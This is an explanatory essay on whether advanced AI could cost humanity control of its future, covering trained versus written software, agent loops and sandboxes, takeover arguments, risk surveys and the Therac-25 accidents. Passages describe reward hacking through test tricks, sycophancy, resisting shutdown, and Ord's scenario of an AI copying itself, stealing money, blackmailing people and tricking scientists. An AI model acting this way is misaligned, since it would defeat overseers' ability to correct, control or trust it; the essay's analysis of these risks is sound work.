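# Why advanced AI could cost humans control of their future when ordinary software could not

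## How written programs and trained AI systems get their behaviour

Software is the set of instructions that determines what a computer does. For most of the history of computing, people wrote these instructions line by line, and payroll systems, word processors and railway timetables still work that way. These are called written programs, or ordinary software. The chatbots and image generators of the 2020s get most of their behaviour from training. Engineers write a program that automatically adjusts a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, using examples or rewards, until the results look good. Those numbers then largely determine what the finished system, called a trained model, produces.

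Some researchers think advanced AI could end humanity's ability to control its long-term future, a fear hardly anyone has had about ordinary software such as payroll programs. Others expect AI to remain about as governable as electricity, and people often respond to the worry by saying that a computer does only what it is built to do.

The saying combines two claims. The first, that the machine carries out its instructions exactly, is as true of a trained model as of a pocket calculator, barring broken hardware. The second, that somebody chose the behaviour, is false even of ordinary software, because software has bugs. When a program has a bug, the machine exactly follows an instruction the programmer wrote and produces a result the programmer never wanted.

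Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, contrasts AI systems with ordinary programs in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He writes that an ordinary program does things because a human "specifically programmed them in". That is true of a program's intended features. He doesn't mention bugs, which are unintended, but they too come from code that a person typed. Another person can read the faulty line, see why it fails and correct it, whereas a trained model that misbehaves usually has no such line.

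### A spam filter, written and trained

A programmer can filter spam with a rule that blocks any email containing the word "prize". The rule's faults are easy to see once someone complains. It blocks a school's letter about prize day, and it lets through a fraud that spells the word with a digit in it. The programmer can then add exceptions one by one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a widely used textbook, gives a similar rule for reviews, which counts a text as positive if "love" appears in it without "don't" in front. It calls such rules fragile because circumstances change and because words interact in more ways than people can easily write down.

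The trained version of the filter gives each message a score:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the number of times "prize" and "meeting" occur in the message, respectively. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how strongly each word counts towards spam, or against it if the weight is negative. (The textbook version also adds a constant, which doesn't matter here.) A standard formula, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts the score z into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and the filter blocks any message above that.

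No programmer types in w₁ and w₂. Both start at zero, and the training program works through emails that people have already labelled, 1 for spam and 0 for the rest. After each email it corrects every weight:

new weight = old weight + step size × (label − p) × x

Jordan Boyd-Graber's university course slides, *Stocastic Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, work through one such update for a word that occurs four times in a document labelled 1, with a step size of 1. Suppose the word is "prize" and the document is a spam email. With the weights at zero, the filter gives p = 0.5, so the weight for "prize", w₁, becomes 0 + 1 × (1 − 0.5) × 4 = 2. If "meeting" occurs once in the same email, the update also mistakenly raises its weight, w₂, to 0.5.

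Suppose the next email is honest and contains "meeting" three times and "prize" not at all. Its score is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so p is about 0.82 and the filter would wrongly block it. The update corrects this by moving w₂ to 0.5 + (0 − 0.82) × 3, or about −1.95, and leaves w₁ unchanged because x₁ is zero. After two examples, the filter gives the spam email a probability of being spam above 99 per cent and the honest one a probability below 1 per cent.

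People picked the two words, labelled the emails and set the step size, but nobody chose −1.95. The line of code that produced that number would work just as well on loan applications. Suppose the labelled emails come from an office where most messages mentioning Lagos happened to be frauds, and the filter counts that word too. It will tend to hold up honest emails from Nigeria. Searching the code for a faulty instruction would turn up nothing, because no one wrote a rule against Lagos and the code works as intended. Fixing the filter takes different examples or more training.

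A system with only two or three weights differs little from a written rule. Anyone can read the numbers, see that "Lagos" has a high one and change it, but people can't do this with a very large system.

### From the filter to a language model

A language model does the same kind of sorting. Jurafsky and Martin explain that predicting the next word amounts to classifying the text so far, with one class for every word in the vocabulary. The models that do this well are neural networks, which the textbook describes as many small classifiers like the spam filter, stacked so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. A person chose "prize" and "meeting" as the words for the spam filter to count, but in a neural network training also determines what the lower layers respond to, so no one has to list those features.

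*microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, implements the whole procedure in 200 lines of ordinary Python. The program takes a list of people's names and trains a tiny model to produce new ones, letter by letter. The model has 4,192 parameters, which start as small random numbers. At each of 1,000 steps, the program takes one name and, at every position in it, computes the model's probability for each possible next letter and for the end of the name. The penalty at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct option. A model with no information gives each of the 27 options a probability of about 1/27, so the penalty is about 3.3. If the model gives the correct option a probability of one half, the penalty is 0.69. The program then calculates, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average penalty, and shifts the parameter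 in the direction that should lower it. This is the same update the spam filter used, with some calculus added to trace the error back through the model's layers.

When training ends, Karpathy's program prints twenty invented names. Its code contains no rule about which letters may follow which, and hardly anything about names beyond the address of the list. The computer still executes the code exactly. Even the random draws that vary the output come from a generator with a fixed starting value, so a second run on the same set-up should print the same twenty names.

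Karpathy says everything beyond his 200 lines is "just efficiency", which seems roughly fair for this stage of training. Commercial developers apply the same idea to trillions of words and fragments of words, and their models have billions of parameters or more. But after this stage a model only continues text, and it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers train it further to make it a usable assistant.

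In one training method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a separate model learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to make answers with high predicted ratings more probable. Where a computer can check the result, developers can reward success directly. For example, the model makes ten attempts at writing a piece of software, a testing program runs them, and training makes the choices behind the passing attempts more probable. The test checks only whether an attempt passes, so training reinforces an attempt that passed by a trick as much as one that did the task properly. Human ratings have a similar flaw because people can prefer answers that don't serve them well, as OpenAI found with an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025.

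The makers of a model thus have a great deal of indirect influence over it. Amodei lists the design of the network, the broad type of data and the training algorithm as things that developers set. They also set the instructions to the raters and the tests that earn a reward. He borrows a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares the developer to a gardener who picks the species and puts up the trellis. The comparison understates how much developers measure and retrain, but it is right that they do not write the model's behaviour directly. If a chatbot gives a customer bad advice about a tax return, its engineers cannot open a file and find the line responsible, because they would find code that multiplies and adds, much like Karpathy's, and a very long table of numbers.

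Researchers have begun to work out what the numbers inside a trained network represent. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million "features", patterns inside the network that correspond to recognisable concepts, in a medium-sized model called Claude 3 Sonnet. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion. When the researchers strengthened one feature, the model brought the Golden Gate Bridge into unrelated conversations. Trained networks are therefore only partly opaque, and they may become less so. Amodei has a stake in this research, which is a reason to discount his optimism about it. His admission that nobody knows precisely why these systems choose one word over another deserves more weight, because his own company sells them.

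### From a model to an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To make it act, engineers place it inside a loop, which is an ordinary written program. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, which Bolin helped build.

Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram to be added to a project's README file. The loop program assembles a prompt, a long text containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note of the current folder and the user's request. One of the tools is a shell, which accepts typed commands. The model outputs either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, in this case a command to display the README file. The model cannot open the file itself, so the loop program runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer text back to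 the model. The model may then request another command, and the cycle continues until an output contains no tool request. Bolin notes that one user request could lead to hundreds of tool requests.

An AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal in this way is called an agent. The term doesn't imply consciousness or a will. An agent differs from a script, an older kind of automation in which a programmer lists the commands in order and the machine runs them. In Codex, the sequence of commands comes from the model's parameters and the results of earlier commands rather than from a programmer, and it will be different for the next project.

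The prompt also contains rules that people wrote in plain English, such as when to ask the user for permission before running a command. These rules are input to the model, not code that the computer executes, and whether the model's output complies with them depends on training. The sandbox is a barrier that limits which folders and network connections a command can reach. Because it restricts the command itself, it can work even when the model's output ignores the rules. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

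Faults in an agent can come from its written code or its trained model. Bolin mentions that an early version of the loop listed some tools in an inconsistent order, which forced the system to recompute text it had already processed. An engineer could find that bug in the code, but when the model chooses a bad command, there may be no faulty line of code to find.

### What the two kinds of system share

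No single obvious property separates trained models from all earlier software. Written programs can also respond to their surroundings, as a thermostat does by following a fixed rule, and route-planning software can plan. Any program can be copied perfectly, and some programs copy themselves. A checkers program was already learning from play in 1959. Trained models also run entirely on ordinary code.

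In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (8 October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki go through a list of this kind and conclude that the difference is "combinatorial". Earlier systems could learn, plan, act and operate at scale, but general-purpose models make it easier to combine such functions, so that abilities acquired in training can be used to act in the outside world across a broad range of tasks.

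A spam filter has learned weights, but it can only block messages. A backup script can access every file a company owns, but a programmer wrote each of its steps. A coding agent combines learned behaviour with the power to run commands, and it works on tasks its makers never saw. A mistake by the filter loses a message, while a comparable mistake by the agent might delete a folder. The same parameters also serve many customers at once, and Sienicki and Sienicki observe that deployments which share a model may share its weaknesses.

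An AI model can adapt in two ways. Training changes its parameters. In use, the model can also respond differently to new instructions and observations without any change to its parameters, but information from one task does not last unless the surrounding software stores it. An agent that changes its plan after a failed command has therefore not necessarily learned anything.

The term "combination" is arguably vague. Smartphones also combined older inventions, and nobody concluded that they threatened the human future. Sienicki and Sienicki do little to make the term more precise. They write the potential of an autonomous system as a function of its capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence, but deliberately leave the function unspecified, so their account can't be used to determine how dangerous a particular system is.

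The consequences of using software depend on the decisions it informs and the actions it can take. Software already runs financial markets and transport, so AI is not harmless just because it is software. The same reasoning can also justify less alarm about a capable system whose access is limited. A model with read-only access to a database cannot directly alter it, however capable the model is. Without tools, an agent can only generate text, though people may still act on what it writes.

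The two authors say that linking learned abilities to action may make AI systems harder to control, but that this does not establish that the outcome would be existential. Anyone who argues that it would be still has to explain how the harm would get past the safeguards and why people could not recover afterwards.

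## Humans and the other great apes: what control of the future means and how it could be lost

Mountain gorillas live in two patches of forest near the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Only a few hundred remained in the 1980s, but by 2018 there were just over a thousand, largely because governments guarded the parks, vets treated injured animals and tourists paid to see them. Gorillas are far stronger than people, find their own food and raise their own young. But their survival over the next hundred years depends mainly on what people decide about farmland, hunting and park budgets, and gorillas take no part in those decisions and cannot undo bad ones.

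The gorillas lack control of the future. For humanity, control of the future means being able to influence its long-term course and reverse its own mistakes. Disempowerment is the loss of that ability, and it can happen without violence or poverty. Mountain gorillas are safer than they were forty years ago but no more powerful. People could also live long, comfortable lives under arrangements they could not change. Their comfort would depend on decisions they no longer made, and it would end if those decisions changed.

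### One system or the whole future

Losing control of a system is much less serious than losing control of the future. It means people cannot notice what a particular system is doing, or cannot stop or change it. If a coding agent deletes a company's files overnight while nobody is watching, the company has lost control of it until morning. Then someone ends the program and restores a backup, and humanity's prospects are unchanged.

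Public warnings often use "loss of control" for something far worse. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The important word is "irreversible". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped to prepare, similarly use the term for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this.

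*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) classifies incidents by whether regaining control is "extremely costly" or "impossible". A loss of control that cost a trillion dollars to reverse would be a disaster, but humanity would still have its future. If control could not be regained, the result could be anything from extinction to a lasting and fairly peaceful irrelevance.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption could also cost humanity control of its future, even if no AI system took charge. If automated attacks knocked out power grids and payment systems so often that no government could carry out a plan lasting more than a month, neither humans nor AI systems would be in control.

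Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes that people often lump together as the end of humanity. Extinction means no humans are left alive. Irreversible collapse leaves survivors who can never rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment leaves people alive, and perhaps prosperous, but with no meaningful influence over where civilisation goes and no realistic way of regaining it.

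Extinction, collapse and disempowerment each need their own evidence. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill people on remote islands and in farming villages that barely depend on world trade, since the fall of governments and banks would not kill them all. Predicting collapse requires showing that survivors could never rebuild, and fifty years without rebuilding would not prove that. Disempowerment requires no disaster, but anyone who predicts it must explain why people could not take back the power they had handed over. Parliaments, for example, let central banks set interest rates. However much power that involves, it isn't disempowerment as long as parliaments could still pass a law to end the arrangement and the law would work.

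The two authors put part of this into a formula. Let p be the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and let Q be the probability that humanity, having suffered it, avoids all three permanent outcomes. The probability of reaching a permanent outcome through a catastrophe is then

p × (1 − Q)

The formula comes without values for p and Q. If p were 10 per cent, the result would be 0.5 per cent with Q at 95 per cent, and 5 per cent with Q at 50 per cent. So two people can agree about the chance of a catastrophe and still differ tenfold about the chance that humanity loses its future through one. The formula leaves out futures in which people lose their influence gradually, without a catastrophe, so a full estimate has to add the probability of those.

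### Whether anyone controls the future now

Humanity can hardly lose control of its future if it doesn't have control now. Nobody planned the Industrial Revolution, for example, or decided on humanity's behalf to adopt the internet.

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, accept much of this. They write that competitive pressure has largely determined the future so far, and that deliberate attempts to shape it have mattered less. Farming societies grew larger than hunter-gatherer ones and gradually displaced them, whether or not farming made anyone happier. States that didn't industrialise fell behind those that did. They also cite Japan, which largely did without firearms for two centuries under the Tokugawa shoguns and took them up again after 1853 to keep Western powers out. Historians argue about how completely Japan had given up guns,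 but the examples of farming and industry support the claim without it.

Whittlestone and Clarke offer a reply in another 2022 publication, *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*. They point out that human attempts to shape the world are currently the only goal-directed process that influences the future. This is slightly exaggerated, since gorillas have goals too, though only local ones. Competition shapes societies, but it has no goal and does not plan to defeat the people who try to restrain it. Those people have sometimes succeeded. Governments and health workers eradicated smallpox, and an international treaty phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. An AI system that pursued its own goals over a long period would be a second source of deliberate influence, and it might work against human efforts.

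I think the reply succeeds, but the objection still changes what is at stake. Humanity has only partial control now, and much of what it could lose is the chance to gain more. Clarke and Whittlestone describe the danger as losing the potential for control. They also think AI could increase humanity's control, for instance by helping rival states make promises that each can trust, so that they waste less on arms races.

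Power is also unequal among humans. If a small group used AI to rule everyone else, most people would lose their say over the future, even though some humans would still control it. Clarke and Whittlestone treat this as a separate danger, but the difference might not matter much to the people being ruled.

### The argument from the human case

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used gorillas to introduce the danger in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that humans owe their dominant position to mental abilities that other animals lack, and that the gorillas' fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If people built machines that surpassed them in general intelligence, humanity's fate would depend on the machines in the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). The philosopher Toby Ord uses chimpanzees for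 the same comparison in *The Precipice*, part of which appeared in Nautilus as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020).

An analogy is easy to nod along to and hard to check. The AI researcher Richard Ngo therefore broke it into separate claims in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), where he calls it the second species argument. In outline:

1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves.
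2. These systems will be agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with human ones.
4. The systems will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

Several AI companies openly aim to build systems that surpass people. Ord cited a 2016 survey in which AI researchers on average gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2061 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Expectations have changed since then, but even a firm date would establish only that AI will surpass human intelligence.

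The claim about agents is open to question. A very capable system could answer questions and stop, as a language model does outside its loop program. People build agents because they are useful, and a company that wants its accounts done would rather not approve every step. But a system can do bookkeeping for a week without having any goals for the wider world. Ngo's argument depends on AI systems having much broader goals, and it isn't obvious that training for ordinary work would produce them.

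The comparison with gorillas is weakest on conflict between goals, because gorillas played no part in designing humans, whereas people choose how to train an AI system and can test it before they use it. Bostrom counts this as humanity's one advantage. Ord doubts that it is enough. He argues that human values are too complex to write down and that nobody yet knows how to infer them fully from behaviour, so developers would end up with a flawed copy. Clarke and Whittlestone give the example of a policing system trained to reduce reported crime. It could do so by preventing crime or by discouraging victims from reporting it, and the training rewards both. A difference between what a system in effect pursues and what its makers intend is called misalignment.

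A misaligned AI system is not always dangerous. Every employee is misaligned with their employer to some extent, and most firms survive. Ord accepts that misalignment could be mostly harmless in some circumstances, but he expects the harm to grow with the system's ability to change the world. He also says that if humans were no longer the most intelligent beings on Earth, that might not be too much cause for concern on its own. His conclusion depends on the claim that the ways people might keep control would fail.

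### Carlsmith's six steps

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, analysed a similar argument about AI systems that make plans and act on them, understand what gaining power would allow them to do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. He estimated how likely each of the argument's six steps was by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

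| Step, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier steps happen | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can make such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Companies or governments have good reason to use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to make than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems take power nobody meant them to have, with damage on the scale of a trillion dollars | 65% | 14% |
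| This grows until practically all humans have lost power for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

His original estimates are less gloomy than their product might suggest. He gave only a 40 per cent chance that safe systems would be much harder to make than unsafe ones. He also gave people a 60 per cent chance of containing the problem after it had done a trillion dollars' worth of damage. His estimate for the last step leaves a small chance that a future outside human control would turn out well.

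The product is very sensitive to small changes in the six figures. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points and the last to 100 per cent gives about 13 per cent, while lowering all six by ten points gives 1.6 per cent. Few people could say with confidence whether their estimate for one of these steps should be 40 or 50 per cent, so the final figure is best read as a rough indication of size. It also covers only one route, leaving out catastrophes that people cause deliberately with obedient AI systems and losses of influence in which no system seeks power.

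The table is useful for showing people where they disagree. Someone who thinks companies will fix dangerous systems before selling them should lower the figure for unsafe versions. Someone who expects governments to act decisively after a huge accident should lower the figure for the accident's growth. Either change can bring the total well below 1 per cent, even for someone who has no doubts about how intelligent the machines will be.

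### What AI researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly. In its 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Half gave 5 per cent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which criticises the question's framing. The surveys' organiser defends their method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and thinks people underrate it because of misunderstandings.

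Both sides of that dispute have reason to be cautious. The question combines extinction with disempowerment, so an answer of 5 per cent could mostly reflect the chance that everybody dies or the chance that people live comfortably but become irrelevant. The wording also affected the answers. A separate group in the same round was asked about catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. That outcome is only one of the ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. The respondents were evidently not calculating their answers from a worked-out model. The survey does establish that concern about losing control of the future is common among people who build these systems, and that many of them consider such a loss unlikely.

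*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a more recent survey, from the autumn of 2026, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could hold that opinion whether they put the risk at 2 per cent or 50 per cent, because it also depends on how bad the outcome would be and what would be lost by delaying.

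Other figures measure different things. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His claim is much stronger than Carlsmith's, despite the similar number, because Carlsmith allowed almost fifty years and counted outcomes that people survive. In late 2025, the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years under business as usual. That is a weaker claim, because financial losses above $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause, were enough to count as catastrophic.

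Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The answers add no evidence about the risk because, as Kauk warns, they are not independent judgements and probably echo the models' training data, which includes the published polls of experts.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to such forecasts altogether. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she says scientific claims must be falsifiable and compares claims that aren't to religious arguments. A forecast that humanity will lose control of its future by 2070 is hard to test in time to be useful. But many of the claims behind it can be tested, such as whether a model cheats when nobody is watching, or whether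 engineers can stop an agent that has gone wrong. Such results should count for more than anyone's overall probability estimate.

### From intelligence to power

Ord describes how a clever AI system could take control. With internet access, it could hide thousands of copies of itself on badly protected computers, take over millions more, steal money through them, and then pay or blackmail people to do its physical work. He notes that criminals have already done each of these things using only the internet, though he added in 2020 that no existing AI system could do any of them. He thinks the system wouldn't need robots, because Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan took control of large parts of the world by persuading other people to fight for them.

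The historical examples support Ord's argument less than he suggests, because the men whose words brought them power each had a party, an army or a tribal following to carry out their orders. Plenty of equally persuasive people without such backing have died in obscurity.

A related objection is that human brains alone did not give people control over gorillas. People with brains much like ours lived as scattered hunter-gatherers for well over a hundred thousand years without controlling what happened to gorillas. In the last few thousand years, human brains hardly changed, but people's knowledge and numbers grew. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but far better on social tasks, such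 as learning a solution by watching someone else.

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human dominance comes from accumulated culture and cooperation. One of his examples is the explorers Burke and Wills, who died in the Australian interior in 1861, in country where Aboriginal people had long fed themselves. The explorers were intelligent enough, but they lacked knowledge that a local community had built up over many generations. If Henrich is right, even a brilliant machine might not be formidable on its own.

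Ngo agrees that culture matters and thinks this helps his case. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they start with much of the accumulated culture that Burke and Wills lacked. A company can also run thousands of copies of a trained model at once, all with the same skills, whereas each human expert takes decades to train. If people overtook gorillas by pooling what they knew, many copies of a capable system might do something similar, and faster.

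But copies do not automatically make a society. Sienicki and Sienicki note that each copy needs computing power, energy and maintenance, that coordination between copies may be unreliable, and that useful work often depends on local information and permissions. The objection from culture is strong against a lone genius machine but much weaker against a large population of copies that can divide up work and check one another's results. Researchers can measure how well AI systems do both.

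Another objection is that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that humans have this wish because of their evolutionary history, and that AI has no reason to share it because it never had to survive in the wild. They are right that intelligence and ambition are different things. Bostrom also argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal.

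The gorillas show why the absence of a wish to dominate is not much comfort. The farmers who cleared their forests had no such wish, but they wanted to grow food on the land where the gorillas lived. An AI could likewise seek money, computing power and freedom from interference because they are useful for many goals, and it might resist being stopped for the same reason. Sienicki and Sienicki rightly note that this tendency depends on the system and its constraints, and that not every capable AI must seek power. The dispute is then about which goals training produces, and neither evolution nor the example of the gorillas can settle that.

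In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have vastly more power than their distant ancestors, with much the same biology, because they have better tools and institutions. On this view, the main concern is how much power people give AI systems, and people can limit that however intelligent the systems become. They can also use AI to increase their own power.

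The difficulty of physical work gives some support to the view that an AI would need more than intelligence to defeat humans. In one popular scenario, an AI system designs a virus that kills everyone. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that assembling a virus is nothing like throwing Lego pieces on the floor and getting the finished model, because the sequence, temperature and order of steps all have to be right. If a good design were enough, he said, developing drugs would be easy.

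The main reply is that AI systems can use the same tools as people. An agent with a company's passwords can use the banks and laboratories the company uses, without having invented them. In the same article, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, notes that many people already ask AI systems which experiments to run, so a much more capable system might trick a scientist into doing the dangerous work. This answers the objection that software has no hands, but not Xing's point that such experiments usually fail. The claim that greater intelligence would prevent most of those failures needs a separate argument.

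People may also hand over the tools without being tricked. David Krueger, head of the nonprofit Evitable, told the L.A. Times that people are already doing this, giving AI more power with each part of the economy it automates. Competition would encourage this, as it encouraged states to industrialise, because a firm or army that refused a real advantage could lose to one that accepted it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the handover to be slow and largely under human direction.

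They are right that power does not follow from intelligence alone. A system that can only answer questions for a careful user stays weak however clever it becomes. But under their argument, safety depends on people continuing to withhold power from systems that would be more profitable with it. Humans have that choice, which gorillas never had, but it is uncertain whether they would use it in time and could still reverse a mistake.

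### Four questions for comparing cases

Four questions are useful for comparing a faulty medical device with a chess program or an AI agent.

1. Who chose the behaviour? If nobody did, as can happen with a trained model, it is harder to rule out a goal that nobody wanted.
2. How many kinds of task does the system cover? A machine that surpasses everyone at one thing leaves people ahead at everything else, including the business of switching it off. Humans outmatched gorillas across nearly every activity that affects who gets the land.
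3. Can the system respond to being stopped? A flood does not change course because someone has built a wall, but a poacher who sees a patrol will try another path. Stopping something that adapts takes more than having the right plan once.
4. Could people restore what they had? This depends partly on the damage and partly on what survives it. No inquiry can bring back the dead, but a society that still has its courts, engineers and elections can repair the system that killed them. Gorillas that lose their forest cannot replant it.

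## The Therac-25 and the Morris worm: serious harm from ordinary software

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that hospitals in the United States and Canada used in the 1980s. It produced a beam of electrons, which could treat shallow tissue directly or strike a target to produce X-rays that reached deeper. Earlier machines of this kind had mechanical and electrical safeguards against a dangerous beam, but the Therac-25 relied on software for much of that protection. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died from the effects.

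In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced the events together from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They could not get detailed information about how the maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had developed its software. Their account is therefore more reliable about what happened in the hospitals than inside the company.

A typical single treatment delivered about 200 rads, an older unit of absorbed radiation. A whole-body dose of 500 rads kills about half the people who receive it, though the Therac-25's beam hit only a small area.

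| Date and place | Estimated dose in rads | Effect on the patient |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer that November |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower | Skin grafts; survived with minor disability |
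| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis; died five months later |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Brain damage; died three weeks later |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Burns; died in April |

The dose estimates are rough, because clinics that simulated the faults afterwards got very different results on different machines. The death count also involves some judgement, because the man who died after the 1987 accident in Yakima already had terminal cancer, and his family argued that the overdose shortened his life.

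### An edit made within eight seconds

In Tyler in March 1986, the operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of the prescribed "e" for electrons. This was a common slip, since most patients had X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return through the other fields and started the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". According to the screen, the patient had received 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested.

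The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so the operator pressed "P" to proceed. The patient had felt something like hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the second dose came. The intercom to the treatment room was broken that day and the video monitor was unplugged, so she did not know anything was wrong until he pounded on the door.

X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater than electron treatment did. Leveson's *Medical Devices* attributes this to a cone-shaped filter that absorbed much of the beam's output in X-ray mode. The filter sat on a turntable that rotated different equipment into place for each kind of treatment. If the machine produced an X-ray-strength beam while the turntable was in the electron position, the filter was not there to weaken it.

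The software ran several tasks at once, and they shared information through common areas of memory. The overdose happened like this:

1. The operator typed "x". The program stored the choice in two bytes of memory, one for the task that set the beam and one for the task that positioned the turntable.
2. The beam task read its byte, chose X-ray settings and began adjusting a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
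3. The operator reached the bottom of the screen, and the program recorded that she had finished entering data.
4. She went back up and changed "x" to "e". The turntable task read the new value and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The beam task should have noticed the edit. It had a delay routine that looked for edits while the magnets moved, but only when a certain flag was on, and the routine turned the flag off at the end of its first run. It missed any edit after that.
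6. Once the magnets were ready, the beam task found the record that data entry was complete and went ahead with the X-ray settings.

A slower correction, made after the eight seconds were up, did not produce this fault. The danger therefore grew as operators became more practised.

Three weeks later the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, and the machine displayed Malfunction 54 again. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with her until they could reproduce the message. He had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce it at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

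AECL's repair to the code was small. The program now left the flag on until all the magnets were ready, and a new variable recorded whether the cursor was still at the bottom of the screen.

### 255 + 1 = 0

A different fault caused the overdose in Yakima in January 1987. The turntable had a third position, in which a mirror and a lamp showed the operator where the beam would fall. The machine was never supposed to fire in this position. After lining up the patient, the operator used a "set" command to rotate the turntable into position for treatment.

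While the machine waited for this command, a routine called Set-Up Test ran several hundred times. A separate routine checked whether the turntable was in the right place, but only if a variable called Class3 was not zero. The programmer had Set-Up Test add 1 to Class3 on every pass to make sure it was not zero.

Class3 occupied a single byte, which has eight binary digits and can hold nothing larger than 255, or 11111111 in binary. Adding 1 should give 100000000, but that has nine digits. The byte kept only the eight zeros, so as far as the program was concerned:

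255 + 1 = 0

The program therefore skipped the check on every 256th pass. The operator in Yakima gave the "set" command during one of those passes, and the software turned on the full beam with the mirror still in its path. The screen showed no dose. After a few seconds the machine paused, and he pressed "P", which probably doubled the overdose.

Faults of this kind are very hard to find by testing. A command given at a random point in the count would coincide with the zero about once in 256 attempts. Someone who tried it 100 times would still have a roughly two in three chance of never seeing anything wrong ((255/256)¹⁰⁰). When AECL's engineers ran their tests after the accident, the machine appeared to work perfectly. They found the fault when they turned from the hardware to the code. Leveson and Turner report that the repair set Class3 to a fixed nonzero number on each pass instead of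 adding 1.

### The same bug on a safer machine

The Therac-20, an older AECL machine, contained the same timing fault that killed the two patients in Tyler. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that the Therac-20 there blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it, then ran without trouble for months. New students made unusual mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. After hearing about Tyler, Borger experimented and traced the blown fuses to the same bug.

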